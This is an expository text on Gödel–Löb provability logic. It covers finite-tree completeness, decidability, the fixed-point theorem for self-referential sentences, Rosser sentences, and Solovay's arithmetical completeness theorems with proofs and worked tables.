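Every formula that GL does not prove has a finite countermodel of this kind. Krister Segerberg proved this in 1971 without knowing that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, and Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently. The countermodel can even be a tree, with a root that sees all the other points and branches that never rejoin:

*GL ⊢ A exactly when A is true at every point of every finite transitive irreflexive tree.*

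The direction from left to right follows from the frame condition. For the converse, suppose that GL does not prove A. The usual construction makes the points out of formulas. We take all subformulas of A and their negations. A set of these is *consistent* if GL does not refute the conjunction of its members, and *complete* if it contains B or ¬B for every subformula B. The points of the model are the complete consistent sets, and a letter is true at the points that contain it. We let x see y under two conditions:

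- For every □B in x, y contains both B and □B.
- y contains some □C that x does not.

The first condition makes the relation transitive, because any boxed formula in a point is also in every point accessible from it. The second makes it irreflexive. We still have to show that a subformula is true at exactly the points that contain it. The proof is by induction on the subformula, and we need Löb's axiom only when the subformula is some □B that is not in x. In that case we have to find a point y that is accessible from x and contains ¬B.

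1. Collect C and □C for every □C in x, and add □B and ¬B. Call this set Y.
2. If Y were inconsistent, GL would prove that the formulas C and □C together imply □B→B.
3. By necessitation, distribution and □C→□□C, the formulas □C in x would then imply □(□B→B).
4. By Löb's axiom, they would imply □B. But x contains ¬□B, so x would be inconsistent.
5. So Y is consistent, and we can extend it to a complete consistent set y. Since y contains □B and x does not, x sees y. And B is false at y, because y contains ¬B.

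Because GL does not prove A, some complete consistent set x₀ contains ¬A, so A is false at x₀. If A has n subformulas, the model has at most 2ⁿ points.

To get a tree, we replace the points with the finite ascending chains that start at x₀, and make each chain's proper extensions accessible from it. If a chain ends in x, the chains accessible from it end in exactly the points accessible from x, so the same formulas are true at the chain and at x.

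This proof requires routine derivations inside GL that textbooks tend to skip, and Perini Brogi had to supply about 120 of them for the HOL Light version. Saitou and Noguchi also checked the step from finite models to trees, which they need for Solovay's theorem.

### Deciding whether a formula is a theorem

Completeness gives a mechanical test for theorems of GL. Given a formula with n subformulas, we check every transitive irreflexive model with at most 2ⁿ points. This is a finite task because only the letters in the formula matter. If none of these models makes the formula false, GL proves it. By contrast, no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

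Searching through trees uses much less memory. Whenever y is accessible from x in the construction, y contains every boxed subformula in x and at least one more. So if the formula has m boxed subformulas, no branch has more than m steps. Each point also needs at most m immediate successors, one for each □B that has to be false there. A program can explore such a tree one branch at a time and discard each branch when it is finished.

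The memory required therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, which places the problem in the class PSPACE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means that no problem in PSPACE is harder. The corresponding problem for S4 is PSPACE-complete too. Whether every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-*time* algorithm is an open question, but most complexity theorists expect that some do not.

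### Failure of compactness

First-order logic is compact: if every finite part of an infinite set of sentences has a model, so does the whole set. GL is not compact with respect to its frames. The standard example is the set

◇p₀, □(p₀→◇p₁), □(p₁→◇p₂), □(p₂→◇p₃), …

Any finite part of the set contains only letters up to some pₙ. Its formulas are all true at a point x followed by a chain y₀, y₁, …, yₙ, if every point sees all the later ones and each pᵢ is true only at yᵢ.

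But the whole set cannot be true at any point x of a frame for GL. The first formula requires x to see a point where p₀ is true. The second requires that point to see a point where p₁ is true, which x also sees by transitivity. The third formula then applies to this new point, and so on, giving an infinite ascending chain, which the frame condition excludes.

So no point of a GL frame makes every formula in the set true, which means that ⊥ follows semantically from the set. But GL cannot derive ⊥ from the set, because a derivation would use only finitely many of the formulas, and those have a model. GL is therefore not *strongly complete*. It is still complete for derivations from finitely many assumptions, since we can combine these into one formula. K (the system with only distribution and the two rules) and S4 are strongly complete.

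### Proofs without detours

A *sequent* Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one in Δ is. Sequent calculi derive such statements, and the *cut* rule lets a derivation use a lemma that does not appear in the conclusion. In GL, the rule for □ derives □Γ ⇒ □A from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, where □Γ is Γ with □ added in front of each formula. As in Löb's theorem, we may assume □A while proving A. Every theorem of GL has a derivation without cut, which contains only subformulas of the theorem. This makes it possible to search systematically for a derivation, and a failed search yields a countermodel, as Becker and Sierra Miranda explain in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026). A simple search can take exponential space, but *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) gives one that needs only polynomial space.

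One can easily show with models that cut is unnecessary, as Saitou and Noguchi do in Lean, but this gives no procedure for removing cuts from a given derivation. The usual procedure shrinks either the lemma or the derivations above the cut. *Syntactic Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic GL via Nested Sequents* (2025) explains that this fails here because □A occurs in both the premise and the conclusion of the rule. Valentini (1983), in *The modal logic of provability*, added a third measure, the "width" of a cut, but his proof was very brief. He built his sequents from sets, which ignore repetitions. Critics later claimed that his procedure might never stop if one keeps track of repeated formulas, and several logicians published other proofs. Goré and Ramanayake, in *Valentini's cut-elimination for provability logic resolved*, settled the dispute in Valentini's favour. Dawson and Goré (2010),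 in *Generic Methods for Formalising Sequent Calculi Applied to Provability Logic*, checked a variant of the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### Scattered spaces

GL also has a topological interpretation. Formulas stand for sets of points in a space, and ◇A stands for the set of limit points of A, the points that have other points of A arbitrarily close to them. Leo Esakia proved in 1981 that Löb's axiom holds in a space exactly when the space is *scattered*, meaning that every nonempty set of its points has a member that is not a limit point of the set. This member corresponds to the last q-point in a frame.

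Finite transitive irreflexive frames are a special case, in which the smallest neighbourhood of a point consists of the point itself and every point accessible from it. Other examples come from the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones (0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω+1 and so on). Merab Abashidze and Andreas Blass independently proved that a single such space, the ordinals below ω^ω, is enough for completeness, meaning that every formula GL does not prove fails somewhere in it.

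## Self-referential sentences and the fixed-point theorem

The diagonal lemma gave us the Gödel sentence, which T proves equivalent to Con(T), and Henkin's sentence, which is a theorem and therefore equivalent to 0 = 0. Neither Con(T) nor 0 = 0 is self-referential. Using GL, we can show that every sentence in a large class of self-referential sentences has an equivalent without self-reference, and we can calculate that equivalent.

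In modal terms, the Gödel sentence solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p, and Henkin's sentence solves p ↔ □p. A *fixed point* of a modal formula A(p) is a formula C that solves p ↔ A(p), so that GL ⊢ C ↔ A(C). The fixed-point theorem of Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin concerns formulas in which every p stands under a □:

*If every p in A(p) is inside the scope of a □, then A(p) has a fixed point that does not contain p and contains no letters that are not in A(p). Any two fixed points of A(p) are equivalent in GL.*

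Suppose the diagonal lemma gives an arithmetical sentence that T proves equivalent to A of itself. The proof of uniqueness will show that T also proves this sentence equivalent to the arithmetical translation of C. So the coding and the construction make no difference, and we can replace the sentence with one that has no self-reference.

Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, call the meaning of the fixed-point theorem negative in an important sense, because diagonalizing a formula built from □ and the connectives will not produce a sentence with essentially new properties. They allow one exception, the Gödel sentence or the sentence in Löb's proof, since we need self-reference once to prove Löb's theorem, after which Löb's axiom suffices.

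### Why there is at most one solution

At a point of a GL model, the truth value of A(p) depends only on the values of p there and at the points it sees. If every p is under a □, only the points it sees matter. Using the completeness theorem, we get two substitution laws:

- GL ⊢ (X↔Y) ∧ □(X↔Y) → (A(X)↔A(Y)), for every formula A(p).
- GL ⊢ □(X↔Y) → (A(X)↔A(Y)), if every p in A(p) is under a □.

This also suggests why the equation p ↔ A(p) has only one solution. At a dead end, every boxed formula is true, so the equation fixes the value of p. We can then find its value at the points whose only successors are dead ends, and so on. Since there are no infinite ascending chains, this procedure reaches every point.

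For a proof inside GL, let q be a letter not in A(p). Let X be the conjunction of p↔A(p), q↔A(q), □(p↔A(p)) and □(q↔A(q)).

1. X → (□(p↔q) → (A(p)↔A(q))), by the second substitution law.
2. X → (□(p↔q) → (p↔q)), because X includes both equations.
3. X → □X, by D3.
4. X → □(□(p↔q) → (p↔q)), from lines 2 and 3 by necessitation and distribution.
5. X → □(p↔q), by Löb's axiom.
6. X → (p↔q), from lines 2 and 5.

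If T proves the equation for two arithmetical sentences, then by D1 it proves all four parts of X. By line 6, T proves that the sentences are equivalent.

De Jongh, Sambin and Claudio Bernardi each proved the uniqueness of fixed points in the mid-1970s. Smorynski (2012), in *speaking of provability logic*, recalls that de Jongh told him of the result in Amsterdam. Smorynski replied that the existence of an explicit solution had to follow from Beth's theorem, which states that if a condition determines p uniquely, some formula without p defines it. Nobody had yet proved Beth's theorem for this logic, but he soon did.

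### Calculating the solution

Beth's theorem does not provide a convenient formula. Suppose, however, that A(p) has the form B(□D(p)), where p occurs only inside D. The solution is then

B(□D(B(⊤))),

where ⊤ is a fixed truth such as 0 = 0.

To prove this, let S be the formula □D(B(⊤)), so that the proposed solution is B(S). We have to show that B(S) is equivalent to B(□D(B(S))). It is enough to show that S is equivalent to □D(B(S)).

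1. S → □S, by D3, because S begins with □.
2. S → (D(B(S)) ↔ D(B(⊤))), by line 1 and the first substitution law, because S and □S make S interchangeable with ⊤.
3. □S → □(D(B(S)) ↔ D(B(⊤))), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. S → □D(B(S)), from lines 1 and 3, because S is □D(B(⊤)).
5. □D(B(S)) → □(S → D(B(⊤))), from line 2.
6. □D(B(S)) → S, by Löb's axiom, because S → D(B(⊤)) is the implication □D(B(⊤)) → D(B(⊤)).

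If A(p) itself begins with □, the calculation is even simpler, since we only have to replace p by ⊤.

When A(p) has several separate boxes, we can give each its own letter and solve a system of equations. *The Case of the Missing Fixed Point Calculation* (Visser 2021) proves this method correct in a more general setting. For example, the sentence "if I am provable, so is my negation" has the equation p ↔ (□p→□¬p). Write q for □p and r for □¬p, so that p is q→r. The equations are then q ↔ □(q→r) and r ↔ □¬(q→r). Replacing r by ⊤ on the right of its equation gives r = □¬(q→⊤), which is □⊥. The equation for q is now q ↔ □(q→□⊥), and replacing q by ⊤ on the right gives q = □□⊥. So p is □□⊥→□⊥.

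There are many other proofs and algorithms. Lindström's *Note on Some Fixed Point Constructions in Provability Logic* gives a simple proof that also shows that Sambin's own algorithm works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a 1990 paper by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson for its short proof and very efficient algorithm.

### Self-referential sentences and their equivalents

The table applies the formula to five sentences, with □ read as provability in PA.

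| Informal reading | A(p) | B(⊤) | Solution | Is it true? | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am not provable | ¬□p | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ | Yes | No |
| I am provable | □p | ⊤ | ⊤ | Yes | Yes |
| My negation is provable | □¬p | ⊤ | □⊥ | No | No, and PA does not refute it |
| My negation is not provable | ¬□¬p | ⊥ | ⊥ | No | No, PA refutes it |
| If I am provable, then q | □p→q | q | □q→q | Yes, for every q | Only if PA proves q |

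For "my negation is not provable", for example, B(x) is ¬x and D(p) is ¬p. So B(⊤) is ⊥, and the solution is ¬□¬⊥. Since ¬⊥ is provable, this is equivalent to ⊥.

That result may be surprising, because the sentence seems to make a modest claim. But it is equivalent to its own consistency with PA, and we have seen that PA refutes any such sentence. The table gives another explanation. If p is equivalent to ¬□¬p, then ¬p is equivalent to □¬p, so ¬p is a Henkin sentence and PA proves it. Similarly, the negation of "my negation is provable" is a Gödel sentence, so "my negation is provable" is equivalent to ¬Con(PA).

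The last row contains the sentence from Löb's proof, and its solution is the same instance of reflection that Critch found by a direct argument.

### Formulas without letters

The first four solutions contain no letters, and neither does □□⊥→□⊥. Such formulas are much easier to handle than formulas of GL in general. The notation □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front, so □⁰⊥ is ⊥. Boolos (1993), in *On GL*, proves that every formula without letters is equivalent in GL to one built from formulas □ⁿ⊥ using only "not", "and" and the other propositional connectives.

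To see why, give each point of a finite GL frame a *rank*. Dead ends have rank 0, and the rank of any other point is one more than the highest rank it sees. By transitivity, a point of rank n sees points of every lower rank and no others. So the truth value of a formula without letters at a point depends only on the point's rank, and we can evaluate it along a single chain of points with ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on. □C is true at rank n exactly when C is true at all ranks below n. In particular, □ⁿ⊥ is true exactly at the ranks below n.

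If C is true at every rank, so is □C, and we can replace □C by ⊤. Otherwise, let n be the first rank at which C is false. Then □C is true up to and including rank n and false afterwards, so it is equivalent to □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. We can simplify any formula without letters this way, starting with the innermost boxes.

As an example, take □(□□⊥→□⊥).

| Rank | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□⊥→□⊥ | □(□□⊥→□⊥) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
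| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 and above | false | false | true | false |

The last column agrees with the column for □□⊥, so the two formulas are equivalent. In arithmetic, □□⊥→□⊥ is the contrapositive of "if T is consistent, then so is T + Con(T)". It is therefore a theorem of T that T proves this implication if and only if T proves its own inconsistency.

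If T is Σ1-sound, the chain also determines which formulas without letters T proves and which are true. Suppose F is false at rank n. Only points of rank n make □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ true and □ⁿ⊥ false, so GL proves F → (□ⁿ⁺¹⊥→□ⁿ⊥). If T proved F, it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥→□ⁿ⊥ and, by Löb's theorem, □ⁿ⊥. But □ⁿ⊥ is a false Σ1 sentence, so T does not prove it. Therefore T proves F exactly when F is true at every rank.

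Whether F is *true* depends only on the high ranks, where every □ⁿ⊥ in F's simplified form is false, as it is in arithmetic. Our self-referential sentence □□⊥→□⊥ fails only at rank 1, so it is true but unprovable.

A formula's value stops changing once the rank reaches its number of nested boxes, so the test is fast. The test answers the 35th question in a list of problems by Harvey Friedman, who asked for a way to decide the truth of sentences built from "PA is consistent" by negation, conjunction and the step from A to "PA + A is consistent". Boolos (1976) takes up this problem in *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency*.

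### When p is not under a □

The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", corresponds to p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution because no formula is equivalent to its own negation in a consistent logic. "This sentence is true" corresponds to p ↔ p, which every formula solves. So without the condition on □, both existence and uniqueness can fail. The diagonal lemma does not give an arithmetical version of the liar either, because no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth.

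According to *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test* (2014), Visser showed that a fixed point still exists under the weaker condition that every p outside the boxes is positive (roughly, not negated). The fixed point may not be unique, however. For example, both ⊤ and ⊥ solve p ↔ (p∧□p).

The fixed-point theorem does not extend to modal logic with quantifiers. Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that the straightforward quantified version of GL lacks the fixed-point property.

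### Rosser sentences

A Rosser sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R whose code is no larger". If we ignore the sizes of the codes, we get "if I am provable, so is my negation", which is equivalent to □□⊥→□⊥. This sentence can't replace R, because a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency, such as PA + ¬Con(PA), proves □⊥ and therefore □□⊥→□⊥, but neither proves nor refutes its Rosser sentences.

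No other formula without sentence letters would work either. U proves every sentence that begins with □, so replacing each outermost boxed subformula with ⊤ shows that U decides the formula.

To study Rosser sentences, Guaspari and Solovay extended the modal language so that it could compare proofs. As Sasaki and Ohama (2003) explain, they added two kinds of formula:

- □A ≺ □B: A has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of B.
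- □A ≼ □B: A has a proof whose code is no larger than that of any proof of B.

In this language, the equation for R is p ↔ ¬(□p ≺ □¬p). The new formulas express Σ1 sentences, so T proves that each implies its own provability. T also proves the basic laws of the ordering. For example, if at least one of A and B has a proof, then exactly one of □A ≺ □B and □B ≼ □A holds. Guaspari and Solovay axiomatized the resulting logic, R⁻, and proved it complete for this arithmetical interpretation. But a review of *Rosser and Mostowski sentences* (1988) notes that Rosser formulas have no fixed points in their system, so the fixed-point theorem does not extend to it.

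Whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent in T depends on the provability predicate. Guaspari and Solovay constructed one predicate for which they are all equivalent and another for which they are not. Both predicates are true of exactly the theorems of T and satisfy D1–D3, so they cannot be distinguished using GL.

Blanck's *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates* (2006) gives explicit predicates of both kinds. The construction changes only the order of proofs, and only if T is inconsistent. We go through the proofs in T in their usual order and list each sentence they show to be a Rosser sentence for the new predicate. A version of the diagonal lemma allows this circular definition. If T is consistent, we never find a proof of a listed sentence or its negation, so the order never changes. If we do find one, T is inconsistent and every sentence has a proof, so we can put the remaining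 proofs in any order.

To make all Rosser sentences equivalent, we list either every sentence before its negation or every sentence after it. The Rosser sentences are all false in the first case and all true in the second. If we never find a proof of a Rosser sentence or its negation, they are all true. T can prove that they have the same truth value in every case.

To make two Rosser sentences inequivalent, we order proofs so that, if T is inconsistent, the first proof of one sentence comes before the first proof of its negation, and the first proof of the other comes after that of its negation. The two sentences then have opposite truth values if T is inconsistent. So if T proved them equivalent, it would prove Con(T), which is impossible for a consistent T.

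These predicates are artificial, and the result does not settle whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent when the predicate is an ordinary one. In *Rosser sentences*, a post to a logic mailing list, Solovay (2003) posed two concrete versions of this question, using the exact codings and proof systems in Stephen Kleene's and Joseph Shoenfield's textbooks. He did not know the answer in either case, or even whether the two answers must be the same. Blanck also called the question open for the usual proof predicate, but wondered how interesting it is, because changing the coding would probably change the order of proofs.

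Even so, all these sentences are true if T is consistent. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) gives a short proof. If a Π1 Rosser sentence were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove the negation, contrary to Rosser's theorem.

Joel Hamkins asked whether a different construction could combine Rosser's weaker hypothesis with the uniqueness of Gödel's sentences. He wanted a formula ρ(x) such that PA + φ neither proves nor refutes ρ(⌜φ⌝) whenever PA + φ is consistent, and such that equivalent sentences φ give equivalent sentences ρ(⌜φ⌝). The formula "PA + φ is consistent" meets the second requirement, but the consistency of PA + φ is not enough to show that PA + φ does not refute this formula. Kurahashi and Visser prove in *Extensional Independence* (2025) that no formula meets both requirements. The diagonal lemma gives sentences φ and ψ such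 that PA proves φ ↔ ρ(⌜φ⌝) and ψ ↔ ¬ρ(⌜ψ⌝).

1. PA + φ proves ρ(⌜φ⌝), so by the first requirement it is inconsistent, and PA ⊢ ¬φ.
2. PA + ψ proves ¬ρ(⌜ψ⌝), so it is inconsistent too, and PA ⊢ ¬ψ.
3. Since PA refutes both φ and ψ, it proves them equivalent. By the second requirement, it proves that ρ(⌜φ⌝) and ρ(⌜ψ⌝) are equivalent.
4. But PA refutes ρ(⌜φ⌝), by line 1 and the choice of φ, and proves ρ(⌜ψ⌝), by line 2 and the choice of ψ. This is impossible if PA is consistent.

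The proof relies on sentences that PA refutes. A suitable formula does exist if equivalent sentences φ need to give equivalent results only when PA + φ is consistent. Kurahashi and Visser construct one by adapting Guaspari and Solovay's method. The formula's values are Rosser sentences of the theories PA + φ.

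## Solovay's completeness theorems

Every theorem of GL holds for provability in T, whichever arithmetical sentences we substitute for its letters. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse for PA. If PA proves every instance of a formula, then GL proves the formula, so GL lacks no axiom. This direction is less obvious. We used a model with three points to show that GL does not prove □p∨□¬p, but those points have nothing to do with proofs in arithmetic, so the model alone does not show that PA fails to prove some instance of the formula.

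A *realization* r assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter. It keeps the connectives and reads □ as the provability predicate, so it turns each modal formula A into an arithmetical sentence r(A). Solovay's two theorems are:

- *GL ⊢ A exactly when PA ⊢ r(A) for every realization r.*
- *GLS ⊢ A exactly when r(A) is true for every realization r.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, because GL is decidable, Solovay's first theorem identifies an interesting part of PA that a program can decide.

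The axioms of GLS are the theorems of GL and all formulas □A→A, and its only rule is modus ponens. For example, GLS proves ¬□⊥ because it is equivalent to the axiom □⊥→⊥. GLS cannot also have the necessitation rule, for the same reason that S4 cannot be the logic of provability in PA.

We can keep both reflection and necessitation if different boxes refer to different theories. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (Akbar Tabatabai, 2018) uses a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the previous one is sound. An outer box refers to a later theory than the boxes inside it. The resulting logic is S4. If the sequence instead repeats a single sound theory, the logic is GLS.

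### A function defined by proofs about its own limit

Suppose that GL does not prove A. By the completeness theorem for GL, A is false at the root of some finite transitive irreflexive tree. Number its points 1, …, n, with 1 as the root, and add a new root 0 that sees all of them. Solovay's idea is to represent the points by arithmetical sentences S₀, …, Sₙ. T should prove that exactly one of these sentences is true, and Sᵢ should imply that Sⱼ is consistent with T whenever i sees j.

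Solovay defines a function f whose values are points of the tree, starting at 0. At step k, if k codes a proof in T of "the limit of f is not z", and z is accessible from the current point, then f moves to z. Otherwise it stays where it is. Let Sᵢ be the sentence "the limit of f is i".

The definition of f refers to proofs about f, which the diagonal lemma allows. The function f moves to a point only when there is a proof in T that f will not stay there. The sentences have the following properties.

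1. *T proves that exactly one of S₀, …, Sₙ is true.* Since f moves only to points that its current point sees, it can never return to an earlier point. So it moves at most n times and then stops.
2. *If i sees j, then T ⊢ Sᵢ→◇Sⱼ.* Suppose that f stops at i but ¬Sⱼ has a proof. We can pad the proof with unnecessary lines, so ¬Sⱼ has proofs with arbitrarily large codes. One of these codes comes up after f has reached i, and f then moves to j, which is a contradiction.
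3. *If i is not 0, then Sᵢ implies in T that T proves "the limit of f is a point that i sees".* Suppose that f stops at i. It moved there because of a proof of ¬Sᵢ. The sentence "f reaches i" is Σ1, so T proves it too, and therefore proves that the limit is i or a point that i sees. The proof of ¬Sᵢ rules out i.
4. *If T is Σ1-sound, S₀ is true.* Suppose that f stops at some other point i. By the argument for property 3, T proves that f reaches a point beyond i. This is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and f does not stop at i after all.

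So f never leaves 0. Therefore T does not refute any of the sentences S₁, …, Sₙ, because a proof of ¬Sᵢ would make f leave 0.

Define the realization r by letting r(p) be the disjunction of the sentences Sᵢ for the points i from 1 to n at which p is true. We now show that, for every subformula B of A and every i from 1 to n, T ⊢ Sᵢ→r(B) if B is true at i, and T ⊢ Sᵢ→¬r(B) if B is false at i. For letters, this follows from property 1, and the induction steps for the connectives are routine. That leaves formulas of the form □C.

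- Suppose □C is true at i. Then C is true at every point j that i sees, so T proves that each of these Sⱼ implies r(C). By property 3, Sᵢ implies that T proves the disjunction of these Sⱼ. So Sᵢ implies □r(C).
- Suppose □C is false at i. Then C is false at some j that i sees, so T ⊢ Sⱼ→¬r(C). A proof of r(C) would therefore give a proof of ¬Sⱼ. By property 2, Sᵢ implies that there is no such proof, so Sᵢ implies ¬□r(C).

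Since A is false at the root 1, T ⊢ S₁→¬r(A). If T proved r(A), it would refute S₁, which we have ruled out. So T does not prove r(A).

### An example with three points

The countermodel to □p∨□¬p has a root, world 1, that has access to two dead ends, worlds 2 and 3. In this model, p is true at 1 and 2 and false at 3. The realization replaces p with the sentence P, which is S₁∨S₂.

A dead end has no further points that could be the limit, so S₂ and S₃ each imply □⊥ by property 3. Together with property 2, this shows what each possible limit implies about T.

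| Limit of f | What it implies about T | P | □P | □¬P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T + Con(T) is consistent | false | false | false |
| 1 | T is consistent but proves ¬Con(T) | true | false | false |
| 2 | T is inconsistent | true | true | true |
| 3 | T is inconsistent | false | true | true |

If T is Σ1-sound, the first row describes the actual situation. T cannot rule out the second row, in which □P∨□¬P is false, so it does not prove □P∨□¬P. By D1, a proof of either P or ¬P would give a proof of □P∨□¬P, so T proves neither P nor ¬P.

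The table also shows that f is needed here only to split □⊥ into two cases, S₂ and S₃, so that a consistent T refutes neither. In T, S₀ is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, S₁ to □□⊥∧¬□⊥, and S₂∨S₃ to □⊥. We can write these three equivalents without self-reference.

### From GLS to GL

The second theorem uses the same function. Let □B₁, …, □Bₘ be the boxed subformulas of A, and let A⁺ be the formula

((□B₁→B₁) ∧ … ∧ (□Bₘ→Bₘ)) → A.

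*GLS ⊢ A exactly when GL ⊢ A⁺.* If GL proves A⁺, then GLS proves A, since GLS proves every □Bᵢ→Bᵢ. For the converse, suppose that GL does not prove A⁺. Then some tree has a root 1 at which every □Bᵢ→Bᵢ is true and A is false. Define f for this tree with T = PA. Let r(p) be as before, but with S₀ included in the disjunction if p is true at 1.

The new root now behaves like a copy of 1. For every subformula B of A, PA ⊢ S₀→r(B) if B is true at 1, and PA ⊢ S₀→¬r(B) if B is false at 1. The proof is again by induction, and only the case where B is □C needs an argument.

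- Suppose □C is true at 1. Then C is true at all the points that 1 sees, and because □C→C is true at 1, C is true there as well. So each of S₁, …, Sₙ implies r(C), and by the induction hypothesis S₀ does too. Since PA proves that one of these sentences is true, it proves r(C), and hence □r(C).
- Suppose □C is false at 1. Then C is false at some point j that 1 sees. The new root also sees j, so S₀ implies ◇Sⱼ and therefore ¬□r(C).

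Since A is false at 1, PA ⊢ S₀→¬r(A). S₀ is true and PA is sound, so r(A) is false. But every realization of a theorem of GLS is true, so GLS does not prove A. This proves both the reduction to GL and Solovay's second theorem.

For example, when A is □p∨□¬p, A⁺ is the formula ((□p→p)∧(□¬p→¬p))→(□p∨□¬p). It fails at the root of the three-point model, where □p and □¬p are both false. So □p∨□¬p has a false realization, which means that PA leaves some sentence undecided. This is the first incompleteness theorem for PA.

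### Splitting inconsistency without self-reference

In 2009, Giovanni Sambin suggested Solovay's theorem on a foundations of mathematics mailing list as an example of an important theorem with essentially only one proof. Dick de Jongh, Marc Jumelet and Franco Montagna had replaced the function f with individual sentences in 1991, but they still obtained these sentences from the diagonal lemma. In *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (2017), Pakhomov gave what he believed to be the first proof that constructs the sentences in an essentially different way.

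His method is easiest to see for the tree with two dead ends. Let log\*(x) be the height of the tallest tower of 2s that is no larger than x, ignoring a detail about where the counting starts. Let E be the sentence "PA has a proof of 0 = 1, and log\* of the smallest code of such a proof is even", and let O be the same sentence with "odd". E and O split ¬Con(PA) into two cases, as S₂ and S₃ do, but neither E nor O refers to itself.

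We need to know that if PA is consistent, so are PA + E and PA + O. Pakhomov starts with a nonstandard model of PA and a suitable nonstandard number u in it. A theorem about "injecting inconsistencies" gives a second model of PA that agrees with the first up to u, but in which the first proof of 0 = 1 has a code between u and 2 to the power 2ᵘ. Between u and this code, log\* can increase only slightly, so Pakhomov can make its value at the code even or odd by choosing u close to a point where log\* changes.

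This argument can be carried out in ACA₀, which proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. So PA proves that if it is consistent, it proves neither E nor ¬E. Since PA does not refute Con(PA), it does not prove □E∨□¬E, and E can serve as the realization of p. For a point with more successors, Pakhomov divides log\* by the number of successors and uses the remainder. For taller trees, he also considers proofs of 0 = 1 in extensions of PA by consistency statements.

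The proof still depends indirectly on self-reference, because it uses the second incompleteness theorem and results of Pavel Pudlák, both of which rest on the diagonal lemma. But the sentences in the realization are explicit, and a reader can understand what they mean without knowing how the proof works.

### Using a failed search in place of a model

Becker and Sierra Miranda keep the self-referential sentences but do not use possible-worlds models. They treat the search for a derivation of A in a sequent calculus as a game between a verifier, who chooses which boxed formula to derive next, and a refuter, who chooses which premise of a propositional rule the verifier must deal with. Every move reduces a measure, so the game always ends, and one of the players has a winning strategy. GL proves A if that player is the verifier; otherwise, the possible plays against the refuter's winning strategy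 form a finite tree.

This tree replaces the countermodel. Its points are the sequents at which the verifier has to choose. Formulas on the left of a sequent are treated as true, and those on the right as false. The function now moves only to immediate successors, and the tree's relation does not have to be transitive, because the rule for □ already copies boxed formulas from each sequent to the next. As a possible-worlds model, the tree may not satisfy all the theorems of GL, but it satisfies enough of them to refute A.

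The game proof gains little for GL alone, since the completeness theorem for finite trees is not hard. It is more useful for logics that have no adequate frames. Becker and Sierra Miranda's main example is ER, a logic with two boxes in which the second theory proves reflection for the first. On a frame, that axiom would require every point reached by the second relation to be related to itself under the first, which Löb's axiom for the first box rules out. Earlier completeness proofs for ER needed specially adapted models, but the game proof for ER is nearly the same as the one for GL.

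### Which theories have GL as their logic

The proof relies on few properties of PA. De Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna showed that the first theorem holds for every Σ1-sound theory that contains IΔ0 + exp, with a natural provability predicate for a simple enough list of axioms. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, report that Solovay's proof can be adapted to every Σ1-sound theory that interprets elementary arithmetic, including set theory with or without the axiom of choice.

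PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, but IΣ1 does not. GL cannot express this difference because it is the provability logic of both theories. This limitation is one reason for studying logics of interpretability.

The proof of the first theorem used Σ1-soundness only to show that T does not refute S₁. For this step, it is enough that T proves none of the sentences □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. To see why, suppose that T refutes S₁.

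1. By D1, T ⊢ □¬S₁. Since S₀ implies ◇S₁, T refutes S₀ too.
2. So T proves that the limit of f is a point other than 0 and 1.
3. Let k be the rank of the old root 1. All the remaining points have lower ranks, and by property 3 a limit of rank m implies □ᵐ⁺¹⊥. So T ⊢ □ᵏ⊥.

If T is consistent but proves □ⁿ⊥ for some n, its provability logic is GL plus the axiom □ⁿ⊥ for the smallest such n, because the argument still works for trees whose root has rank below n. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so n is 1 and its provability logic is GL + □⊥, in which every boxed formula is a theorem.

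### What one theory proves about provability in another

GL consists of the laws about provability in PA that PA itself proves, and GLS consists of those that are true. The laws about provability in PA that another theory V proves form the provability logic of PA *relative to* V.

Giorgi Japaridze found a natural case between GL and GLS. Let V be PA plus reflection for Σ1 sentences, that is, □σ→σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. The resulting logic D extends GL by the axioms ¬□⊥ and □(□A∨□B)→(□A∨□B), and like GLS it lacks necessitation. The second axiom holds because □A∨□B is always Σ1. Noguchi notes that D lies strictly between GL and GLS. The table shows which logics prove some familiar formulas.

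| Formula | GL | D | GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p→□□p | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬□⊥ | no | yes | yes |
| □(□p∨□q)→(□p∨□q) | no | yes | yes |
| □p→p | no | no | yes |
| □(□p→p) | no | no | no |

Lev Beklemishev proved that every provability logic of this relative kind belongs to one of four families.

- The first family adds to GL any collection of the formulas □ⁿ⁺¹⊥→□ⁿ⊥, each of which fails at exactly one rank. For example, V = PA + Con(PA) adds □⊥→⊥.
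- The second adds a single formula that restricts the rank to a finite list, as □ⁿ⊥ does.
- The third consists of the formulas that D shares with some logic in the second family.
- The fourth does the same with GLS in place of D.

D and GLS themselves correspond to an empty list of ranks. For this list, the logic in the second family is inconsistent and so contains every formula.

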